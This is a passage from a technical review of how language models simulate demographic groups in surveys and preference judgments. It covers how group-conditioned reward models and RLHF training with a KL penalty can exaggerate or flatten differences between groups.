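The overall average also predicts some groups better than others. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures an estimate by the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to get an equally accurate one. Across 113 poll questions, the overall result was as accurate an estimate for party groups as interviewing 11 of their members. For 20 demographic and political groups in the General Social Survey, it was as accurate as interviewing 36. On a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, this means the average typically misses a party group by about 15 percentage points and a General Social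 Survey group by about 8 ($0.5/\sqrt{11}\approx 0.15$ and $0.5/\sqrt{36}\approx 0.08$). A model doesn't have to be very accurate to beat the average for Republicans, but it does for most other groups.

A simulated gap between groups can be useful even when the simulated overall result is wrong. The same paper took the difference between a model's estimate for a party group and its estimate for everyone, and added it to the real overall result. With GPT and Claude models, this was worth 14 to 65 interviews, even when the model made the two estimates in separate prompts, which weakened the method. The real overall result alone was worth 11 interviews, so these models' estimates contain some information about how the parties differ.

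### One model with opposite errors

The choice of model may explain the conflict. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large US survey, and found that some predicted policy opinions much better than others. Models can also make different kinds of errors. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Aiello, 2026), models generated social networks for personas based on real Americans. Some models kept Democrats and Republicans further apart than survey responses indicated, while others mainly gave people too little contact with Republicans.

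Wang, Shan and Ku's results isolate the effect of the model, because all 11 open-weight models received the same prompts for the same people. In the Pew survey, the median ratio of simulated to real gap ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-6.1 Terra, the newest OpenAI model they tested, had a median ratio of 0.64. The choice of model therefore strongly affects how much the gaps shrink, although no model's median ratio was above 1.

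In the European Social Survey results, Suchecki and Florès found that country made up a smaller share of the predictable variation in both models' answers than in people's. That smaller share can still be a larger amount, because the persona as a whole had a much stronger effect on the models' answers than on people's. Multiplying each share by the total explained variance in human units gives about 0.06 for people, 0.09 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5-mini. On this rough calculation, Gemini slightly exaggerated the differences between countries and GPT-5-mini understated them, although both models were given the same personas and questions.

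The choice of model can't explain why Chen and colleagues found inflation where Wang, Shan and Ku found shrinkage, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. On Chen and colleagues' US questions, the model's median gap between groups was at least 1.3 times the real one. In Wang, Shan and Ku's study, it was 0.27 times the real one for Pew and 0.06 times for the ISSP.

Both studies suggest that larger models make group differences wider. In Wang, Shan and Ku's study, all five larger models produced wider gaps than the smaller versions from the same families. Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 over-determined more than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and that Llama 70B did so more than Llama 8B on most comparisons. Widening the gaps was an improvement in the first study, where they were too small, but made the results worse in the second, where they were too large.

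### Answer format

One might expect a model to exaggerate group differences more when it gives one answer per person than when it gives a probability for each option. Chen and colleagues tried both with the same models. The table gives their median stereotyping index, leaving out Llama 8B because many of its probability answers were unusable.

| | Single answer | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, US | +0.048 | +0.059 |
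| Sonnet 4.6, US | +0.081 | +0.104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, US | +0.051 | +0.031 |
| Haiku 4.5, international | +0.087 | +0.056 |
| Sonnet 4.6, international | +0.107 | +0.103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, international | +0.136 | +0.054 |

Asking for probabilities roughly halved over-determination for Llama 70B but made it slightly worse for both Claude models on the US questions. This isn't quite a controlled test of the format, because the medians cover different numbers of comparisons (8 or 12 on the US questions, for example) and 40% of Haiku's international probability answers were invalid. The index for probabilities also depends on whether the calculation keeps the uncertainty inside each stated distribution. The table does show that over-determination persists when a model can express uncertainty.

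Wang, Shan and Ku didn't ask the open-weight models to state probabilities. They asked for a single option and calculated how likely the model was to give each one. If $p_i(a)$ is the probability that the model answers $a$ for person $i$, the expected share of a group of $n_g$ people who give that answer is

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}p_i(a)$$

whether researchers average the probabilities or draw one answer per person from them. A model that gives support a probability of 60% for everyone in one group and 40% for everyone in another will show a 20-point gap on average either way. The gap would grow to 100 points only if the model always gave its most probable answer. Chen and colleagues collected single answers at temperature 1, which draws from the model's own probabilities, so their single-answer gaps and Wang, Shan and Ku's gaps measure nearly the same thing. The difference between single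 answers and distributions therefore can't be the main reason for the conflict.

The answer format could still explain part of the difference between Pew's twins and Wang, Shan and Ku's simulated panelists. Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that Pew turned common attitudes into nearly unanimous ones by taking one answer per person. That would happen if the model almost always gave its most probable answer, but random draws alone wouldn't have this effect.

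Prompt wording is harder to rule out. On Chen and colleagues' US questions, reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers, while rerunning the same prompt changed 1% to 3%. Shor and colleagues also report severe sensitivity to wording. Each team wrote its own prompts, so some of the conflict may come from differences between the prompts that neither team studied.

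### Earlier answers in the prompt

Chen and colleagues gave the models only demographics, while Wang, Shan and Ku added eight earlier answers, which might have pulled each simulated person away from the group's stereotype and so narrowed the differences between groups. To test this, Wang, Shan and Ku ran seven of their models without the earlier answers. Given only the respondent's own profile, the median model reproduced 40% of the differences in the Pew survey and 34% of those in the ISSP. With the eight answers added, it reproduced 42% and 35%.

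This comparison isolates the effect of earlier answers, since the people, questions and models stayed the same. Its one weakness is that it counts a simulated gap as reproduced whether the gap is the right size or three times too wide. Still, if removing the answers had widened all the gaps, more of the missed differences should have crossed the 5-point threshold, and the share reproduced barely changed. Pew's twins also had earlier answers and still exaggerated group differences. Earlier answers therefore don't seem to explain the shrinkage, and they don't reliably prevent inflation.

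### Politics and other labels

The content of the profiles is a more promising explanation. Chen and colleagues told the models each American's political views and party, and their most extreme US results are for groups divided by political views. Jeoung and colleagues also found exaggerated differences between the parties. Wang, Shan and Ku's profiles contained no political information, and their weakest results were for religion and ethnic origin. The median ratio was 0.00 for religious groups on attitude questions in the Pew survey and 0.01 for ethnic groups in the ISSP.

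People have written a lot about what conservatives think of gender roles, and much less about what Catholics think of federal retirement benefits. A model could easily learn the first link too strongly and the second hardly at all. That would fit Suchecki and Florès's finding that models overuse attributes that resemble the question. It would also fit the income example, where the label suggests the answer and the simulated gap was slightly too wide, at 51 points instead of 45.

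But politics can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues' international profiles had no political information, and the models inflated gaps there too. Ratto found that models sharpened some differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

Ratto's results also conflict with the distinction between circumstances and attitudes. On certain questions, Ratto's models erased group differences in circumstances, such as access to services and other lived experiences, whereas Wang, Shan and Ku's models reproduced most differences in circumstances. The Pew questions on circumstances were about money, and it's much easier to guess from someone's income whether they have savings than whether they had trouble getting a service. Whether the label makes an answer seem obvious may matter more than whether the question is about a fact or an opinion. This guess fits both studies, but neither measured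 it.

Wang, Shan and Ku showed that naming an attribute in a profile creates differences between the groups it defines. As they removed fields from the profile, the share of differences that the models reproduced fell by 8 to 14 percentage points for the removed attributes and by at most 2.5 points for those that remained. Without religion in the profile, for instance, the median model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups instead of 23%. Removing party in the same way would show whether a political label makes gaps too wide on questions where a religious label leaves them too narrow.

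The same label may produce different errors in different models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found biases in opposite directions on a question about vaccines. All three models in that study predicted Republicans less accurately than Democrats. They also avoided the neutral option, which real respondents often choose because they have no opinion. Replacing "no opinion" with a definite view could widen a gap or narrow it, depending on which view the model gives.

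### Which gaps count

Some of the disagreement also comes from the measures, because the stereotyping index can rise while the gap between groups shrinks. Suppose that real support is 60% and 40% in two equally large groups, and a model estimates 100% and 90%. The gap is half its real size, but group membership explains 5.3% of the variance in the model's answers ($0.05^2/0.0475$), compared with 4% for people. Chen and colleagues could therefore find over-determination in the same answers where Wang, Shan and Ku would find shrinkage.

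This alone can't reconcile the studies, because Chen and colleagues also found that the gaps themselves were too wide. But they counted the widest gap on every question, even where the groups hardly differ. Wang, Shan and Ku left out every pair with a real gap below 5 points, so their analysis would have missed the 74-point education gap.

The selection of questions matters if simulated gaps are only loosely related to real ones. A model that put every pair of groups 12 points apart would have a gap-inflation factor of 3 where the real gap is 4 points and 0.5 where it is 24. Researchers would report inflation if they studied the first kind of question and shrinkage if they studied the second. Real models are less crude than this, but they often rank the wrong group higher, and Ratto found that they rarely identify which groups differ most.

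Selection does not explain all of the results. Americans with different political views do differ on gender roles, and Chen and colleagues' models exaggerated that difference at least sixfold, measured by share of variance. A model that predicted the same gap between groups on every question would be more likely to understate a large difference like this one.

The most plausible way to reconcile these findings is that a model separates groups by how strongly their labels suggest an answer, which often has little to do with how much the groups really differ. Political labels would then tend to inflate differences, as would any label that suggests a difference where hardly any exists. Differences by religion and ethnic origin would shrink more often, because they are often harder to infer from the label. Small simulated samples also make the inflation look greater than it is. The studies support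 each part of this account separately, but none varied the label while keeping the model, questions and measure fixed and counting small gaps as well as large ones.

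## Reward models and AI judges that stand for a group

A simulated survey estimates the share of a group that holds each opinion, but a reward model only scores each response. To tell whether a reward model caricatures a group, one has to work out what its scores imply about the group's members.

### From preferences to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. If responses $a$ and $b$ have rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that someone prefers $a$ is

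$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Equal scores mean an even split. If 60% of a group prefers $a$, the difference is

$$r_a-r_b=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

If 95% prefer $a$, the difference is about 2.94. A reward model that assigned this difference to the first group would make $a$'s lead about seven times too large.

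The formula does not make this mistake inevitable. Developers fit the scores with the same cross-entropy penalty as in pretraining, so with enough comparisons from a representative sample of the group, the lead settles at 0.41. But if developers first reduce each comparison to the group's majority choice, the data look unanimous, and a larger lead always lowers the penalty.

The usual test of a reward model wouldn't detect the exaggeration because it measures accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the person preferred. A model that gives $a$ a lead of 0.41 and one that gives it a lead of 2.94 both rank $a$ first, so both are right for 60% of the group.

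### What one score leaves out

Even a correct lead of 0.41 can describe very different groups. In one, every member mildly prefers $a$ and would pick it six times out of ten. In another, 60% of members always pick $a$ and 40% always pick $b$. Both groups choose $a$ 60% of the time, so they get the same scores. Asking everyone to compare the pair again would distinguish the groups, because only 52% of the mild group would repeat their choice ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), while everyone in the divided group would. A chatbot that always gives response $a$ would slightly annoy members of the mild group from time to time, but it would let down the same 40% of the divided group every time.

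Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the model's inputs. It includes both one person's inconsistency and lasting disagreement between people. Telling the model which demographic group a person belongs to leaves most of this disagreement unexplained, because demographics explain little of the variation in most preferences.

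Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of its users have high incomes and lose one unit of usefulness when it mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant helps users by 1.2 units on average, but a reward model would score it 1.39 lower than leaving the grant out, because only 20% of users prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

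When there are more than two responses, a reward model doesn't always give the majority's favorite the highest score. Suppose that 60% of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other 40% ranks them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others. A wins 60% of the time against both rivals. B wins 40% of the time against A but always beats C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score. A single score for the group can therefore favor a compromise over the majority's first choice, so a reward model doesn't necessarily overstate the majority view.

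Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it mixed the two. The lower figure for the mixed data shows that the method detected the hidden disagreement. But the method can't distinguish groups with firm, opposing preferences from individuals who judge inconsistently, because both count as hidden context and can widen the range of scores.

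### Three kinds of group-conditioned judge

Developers can make a model stand for a group in three ways. They can name the group in the prompt of a general reward model, train a reward model on the group's own comparisons or ratings, or ask an ordinary language model to judge responses given a demographic profile.

The only direct test of whether models exaggerate differences between groups covered language models given profiles, and it used ratings of short texts, not choices between chatbot responses. Researchers have checked whether prompted reward models favor stereotyped sentences and how well they match groups' opinions, but neither check measures caricature. There seems to be no published test of whether reward models trained on a group's labels inflate the gaps between groups or flatten the differences within them.

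A lack of suitable data is a likely reason. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics. PRISM does include them. Its participants, who came from many countries, talked with chatbots and rated the responses in their own conversations, so the data rarely show several members of a group judging the same pair. Without such overlap, researchers can't tell whether a model that predicts 95% of a group will prefer one response should have predicted 60%.

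### Naming a group in a reward model's prompt

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, a researcher named Elle tested seven open reward models on US survey questions. Each answer option served as a response to the question, and Elle converted the rewards into shares:

$$\text{share}(c)=\frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r_{c'}}}$$

This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Elle then compared the shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

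When the prompt named no group, the seven models mostly agreed on which groups they matched better, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. The best matches included people from the American South and people with less formal education, and the worst included some religious groups and people at the political extremes. In a similar comparison with PRISM participants, the absolute fit ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that variation may reflect how far apart a model's scores are rather than what it favors. A model with nearly equal scores produces nearly even shares, which are never very far from a divided group's answers.

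Elle then added a group to the prompt as a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member, or an interview question with its answer. This changed fit only slightly, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched a group better without the added text. A reward model whose scores barely respond to the group's name will more likely shrink the gaps between groups than exaggerate them. But the seven models date from about 2023, and newer reward models may respond more.

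Elle's tests for stereotypes gave mixed results. One test, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation of a sentence. A model called Ultra RM preferred the stereotyped continuation for every kind of group. Yet it was one of the best models on BBQ, a set of questions for which a stereotype often suggests an answer that the text doesn't support. Three other models were about equally likely to choose any of the StereoSet continuations, including the irrelevant one, which suggests that they couldn't do the task. Naming a group in the prompt made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one model less likely.

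*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) explains some of this inconsistency. It tested 27 models on StereoSet, including 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve of the 16 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. Biases in different directions can also cancel out within a model. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, chose the stereotyped continuation in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but the figures by topic work out at about 64% for gender, 58% for occupation, 43% for race and 40% for religion.

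A model that avoids stereotypes can still judge poorly. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes the most, but it ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, that share fell to about 13%, and the model's overall preference for anti-stereotypes disappeared.

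These tests show what reward models favor in text about a group, but not what the models predict the group's members would favor. A reward model could score a sexist sentence highly and still estimate women's preferences well, or score every stereotyped sentence low and still predict that all women want the same response.

### Learning from a group's own labels

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that predicts how each of thousands of individuals would rate the toxicity of a social media comment, rather than treating a group as having one opinion. A user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit the description from the training data, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and returns the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed.

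The training data contained 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.90 points. The error was 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups and 0.61 for the full version, which was also given each rater's identity. Group membership alone brought less than a third of the improvement. Among the racial groups, the full version reduced the average error most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. When online moderators chose the juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

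Jury learning handles the problem of a single group score well, since it can show a user which jurors dissent. But the error figures don't measure whether the simulated jurors disagree as much as real ones. The simulated jurors probably disagree less, because Gordon and colleagues trained the model to minimize squared error, which favors predictions near each juror's average rating. The system also needs earlier ratings from every juror.

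Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found that a model can appear to learn about groups when it is learning about individuals. They fitted the language model Llama 3 8B with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use and trained it on 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people gave for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but made almost no difference for new people.

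The improvement came mostly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, so that their profile identified them individually. Predictions for raters with common profiles improved little or not at all. Rater ID numbers improved predictions much more than demographics did, and adding demographics to the IDs didn't help further. IDs also brought the predicted ratings closer to the real distribution on texts that divided people, which suggests that learning about individuals preserves disagreement better.

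If only a few dozen people supply a group's comparisons, a reward model may learn their personal tastes instead of the group's. Testing the model on comparisons by other members of the group would reveal this error, but testing it on new comparisons by the same people wouldn't.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did test on new people. They trained general reward models further, each on PRISM participants from one of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They also tried training only on comparisons where a country's participants disagreed with the general model, to focus on what was distinctive about the country. The table shows average accuracy for the smaller of their two models, which is from the OpenAssistant project.

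| Further training | All comparisons from the country | Comparisons where the country disagreed with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| All comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Disagreements only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| All, with strong disagreements counting less | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Disagreements only, with strong ones counting less (tuned) | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on disagreements produced a reward model that was worse than chance at predicting the country's preferences overall. This is close to caricature, because the model learned what set the country apart and lost what its people shared with everyone else, though Oh and colleagues didn't set out to test for that. The effect is also partly mechanical, because every training example trained the model to reverse its earlier judgment. A model that reversed all its judgments would score about 41% overall.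 The larger model, Tülu 3, scored 39% after the same training, close to the 37% that full reversal would give it.

Giving strong disagreements less weight has the opposite risk of making countries look more like the general model. Applying this method to all the comparisons cut accuracy on the distinctive ones from 27.4% to 18.2%. For the smaller model, combining the two methods gave the best overall accuracy, but it was only 1.3 points higher than with ordinary training. For Tülu 3, ordinary training on a country's comparisons added 0.3 points to the general model's accuracy. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that group labels carry little information about new people.

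None of these accuracies shows how much people within each country disagreed. A score of 62% could come from a poor model, or from one that always picks the majority's choice when people usually split about 60 to 40.

Developers can also remove dissent before training begins. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built training pairs for 13 US groups from Pew survey answers. In every pair, the preferred response argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected one argued for another option. A 51% majority therefore produced the same kind of data as a 95% majority. The researchers also dropped questions on which the groups being compared had the same most common answer, which left 450 of 1,065 training questions for the comparison of men and women. Such data caricature groups in two ways, by erasing minority views within them and by leaving out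 much of what they have in common.

Zhao and colleagues trained chatbots on the pairs without a separate reward model, but the same pairs could train one. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, the untrained chatbots gave a particular group's answer 29% of the time. Training raised this to 41%, while naming the group in the prompt raised it only to 30%, so the training taught the models something specific to each group. Zhao and colleagues counted only whether the top answer matched, and they acknowledge that their method discards disagreement within groups.

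### Judging under a demographic profile

Language models with profiles are the easiest group judges to build, and the evidence on them is the most direct. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Daniela Occhipinti, Andrea Piergentili and Marco Guerini tested 23 open-weight models on three of Orlikowski and colleagues' tasks: rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, all on five-point scales. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings by real people who fit the profile. They also ran every model without a profile and compared the results with the same human ratings, as the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends.

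Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the group it named. It helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, left two unchanged and made five worse. The average change was small, but the effects on particular groups were larger. Profiles moved instruction-tuned models toward White raters and men, and away from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The worst results were for offensiveness, where fit with Black women fell by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models did no better at using a profile.

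Occhipinti and colleagues describe profiles as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. That matches the results for race but not for education, where profiles improved the fit for people who had only finished high school and worsened it for people with graduate degrees. For politeness, no minority profile made the fit worse.

How far each profile moved the average rating is more useful evidence of stereotyping than a worse fit, which doesn't necessarily mean a stereotype. Subtracting one profile's shift from the other's, using the published averages, gives a rough estimate of the gap between two groups. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

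| Difference in average rating | People | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 | +0.019 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 | +0.008 |
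| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 | +0.002 |

On offensiveness, instruction-tuned models overstated the gap between Black and White raters by about 50% and produced a gap between women and men that the human ratings don't show. A stereotype that some groups are easily offended would produce both errors. On politeness, the models reversed the racial gap, and on intimacy they halved the gap between women and men. Judges given demographic profiles therefore inflate some differences and shrink or reverse others, much as simulated survey respondents do. The real gaps are small, so the ratios are uncertain, but a gender gap of 0.043 on offensiveness where human raters show none is hard to dismiss.

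A better fit can also be misleading. Without a profile, the models' average politeness rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Almost any profile raised the models' ratings, which improved the fit whether or not the group found the emails more polite than average. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's real difference from the average.

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning may cause the unequal effects of profiles, because profiles helped base models with every group. But base models started further from people's ratings, by 0.077 on average, so they had more room to improve. They had also overrated how offensive the comments were, and most profiles lowered their ratings. Judging by the table, tuning probably contributes to the exaggerated racial gap in offensiveness ratings, since base models got that gap nearly right.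 But it can't explain the reversed gap in politeness ratings, because base models show it too.

Instruction-tuned judges probably understate disagreement within groups too. Their probabilities were far more concentrated than the base models', with an average entropy of 0.27 compared with 0.92, where 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread. For one angry comment about abortion laws, two of four women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Llama 70B, judging as a woman, gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 0.84 and "very offensive" almost none. Four women are too few to show how women in general would rate the comment, and each text had only about six ratings from all groups combined. Measuring how much disagreement a judge removes would require texts rated by dozens of members of the same group.

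## Training a model on a group's predicted preferences

A reward model can predict a group's preferences correctly and still produce a chatbot that caricatures the group. Training pushes the chatbot toward the highest-scoring responses, so it can end up giving one response almost every time even if that response scores only modestly higher than the others. If the scores come from simulated members of the group, training can also magnify the simulation's errors.

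### How a small majority becomes a large one

Developers usually want a policy that earns high rewards without moving far from the model they started with. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write this objective as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability distribution over responses to a request, $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

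At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This means that

$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

has the same value for every response. Setting the values for two responses $a$ and $b$ equal and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

If a share $p$ of the group prefers $a$, a correct Bradley–Terry reward model gives $a$ a lead of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so

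$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The final odds are the starting odds times the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 60/40 preference has odds of 1.5, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 57.7, so the policy gives the majority's response 98.3% of the time. That share rises to 99.9999% for an 80/20 preference, which has odds of 4, because $4^{10}$ is just over a million.

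| Share of the group that prefers the response | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 75% | 75% | 99.6% | 99.998% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A rough calculation shows why the minority's response, $b$, disappears. With a 60/40 preference, the reward for $a$ is 0.41 higher than for $b$, so moving from an even split to always giving $a$ raises the average reward by 0.20. The penalty for this change is $\beta\ln 2$, which is 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.69 when $\beta$ is 1. Always giving $a$ is therefore better than an even split when $\beta$ is 0.1, but worse when $\beta$ is 1.

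*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result and reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Its version for more than two responses assumes that a single set of scores can fit all of the group's comparisons. In the earlier example where a compromise had the highest Borda count, training would amplify the compromise rather than the majority's first choice.

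The result also extends from single responses to opinions, which a chatbot can word in many ways. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) considers two opposing views where every response expressing one outscores every response expressing the other by at least some margin. Training then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring view relative to the other by at least the factor the formula gives for that margin.

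Some developers leave the policy unchanged, have it write several drafts, and show the user the one that the reward model scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls this best-of-N selection and analyzes it alongside penalized training because both favor high-scoring responses. A correct reward model would rank the majority's view first whether 51% or 95% of the group held it. If each of ten drafts is equally likely to express either view, the user would therefore see the minority view only when all ten express it, about 0.1% of the time.

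### When the labels already exaggerate

Suppose a developer replaces the group's members with simulated ones, and 75% of the simulated members prefer $a$, compared with 60% of the real ones. The preference odds double from 1.5 to 3. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the final odds grow by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the minority response's share falls from about 1.7% to about 0.002%. At a $\beta$ of 1, it would fall from 40% to 25%, which reproduces the simulation's error without enlarging it.

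At 0.1, the exaggerated labels do little extra damage in percentage points, because training on correct labels already removes most of the minority's responses. If a separate chatbot were trained on the true preferences of each of the two groups, where 60% of one and 40% of the other favor a policy, the chatbots would express support 98.3% and 1.7% of the time. The 20-point gap between the groups would become a 97-point gap between the chatbots, and exaggerated labels could add only another 3 points.

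Chatbots trained on predicted preferences can exaggerate the gap between groups even when the labels understate it. If simulated members put support at 52% in one group and 48% in the other, the trained chatbots would express support 69% and 31% of the time. The gap would be 4 points in the labels, 20 points among real people and 38 points between the chatbots. Evidence that simulations shrink group differences is therefore little reassurance that a model trained on those simulations will not exaggerate them.

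A simulation that gets the majority wrong does more harm. If 55% of a group prefers $a$, correct labels produce a policy that gives $a$ 88% of the time. If the simulated share is 45%, the policy gives $a$ only 12% of the time. Misportrayal is therefore especially dangerous when opinion is almost evenly divided.

Training can also nearly erase the difference between two groups whose majorities prefer the same answer. If 60% of one group and 75% of the other prefer it, their chatbots would give that answer 98.3% and 99.998% of the time.

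Raising $\beta$ won't help if every simulated member gives the group's modal answer. The preference odds are then infinite, as is any positive power of them, so the best policy always gives the majority's response, even at a $\beta$ of 1. In practice, training stops before the policy reaches that point. Raheja and Pochhi discuss a related weakness of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO tends to overfit when the preferences in its data are unanimous.

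### Explaining preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" and attributed it mainly to the starting model. Even at a $\beta$ of 1, the policy matches the group's preferences only if the starting model gives every response the same probability. If the starting model gives response $a$ 90% of the time and response $b$ 10% of the time, a 60/40 preference for $a$ produces a policy that gives $a$ 93% of the time. If the starting model never gives $b$, no finite reward can make the policy give it. They treated a small $\beta$ as a separate source of bias and noted that at 0.1, preferences above 70% become probabilities above 99%.

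To look for collapse in practice, Xiao and colleagues had two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of responses. The starting models often gave one response in a pair a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even. This is weak evidence about opinions. As the researchers note, a response's probability generally falls as it gets longer. A model could also express two opinions equally often and still give very different probabilities to two particular responses.

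Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the best policy gives each response in proportion to the reward model's preference for it. A modified version that keeps the text natural reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match. But the Llama policy's responses had lower entropy, a measure of variety, than those from standard training (0.79 compared with 1.05). The mismatch score also can't measure the effect of a small $\beta$, because it divides the rewards by $\beta$ before computing the preferences the policy should match.

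A policy that only maximizes reward always gives the top-scoring response, even if just 51% of the group prefers it. The Kullback–Leibler penalty helps retain minority responses, but at the usual values of $\beta$ it is too weak to preserve their shares. Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. both attribute the loss of minority responses to this penalty, which is slightly misleading because removing it makes the loss worse.

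Developers can't simply raise $\beta$, since that would also keep the policy close to the starting model and lose much of the benefit of training. Slocum and colleagues' solution, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into two parts with separate weights:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the policy gives responses that the starting model considers unlikely. With two responses, the best policy has odds of

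$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Standard training is the special case where $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the starting odds are equal, a 60/40 preference produces 60/40 responses for any $\beta$.

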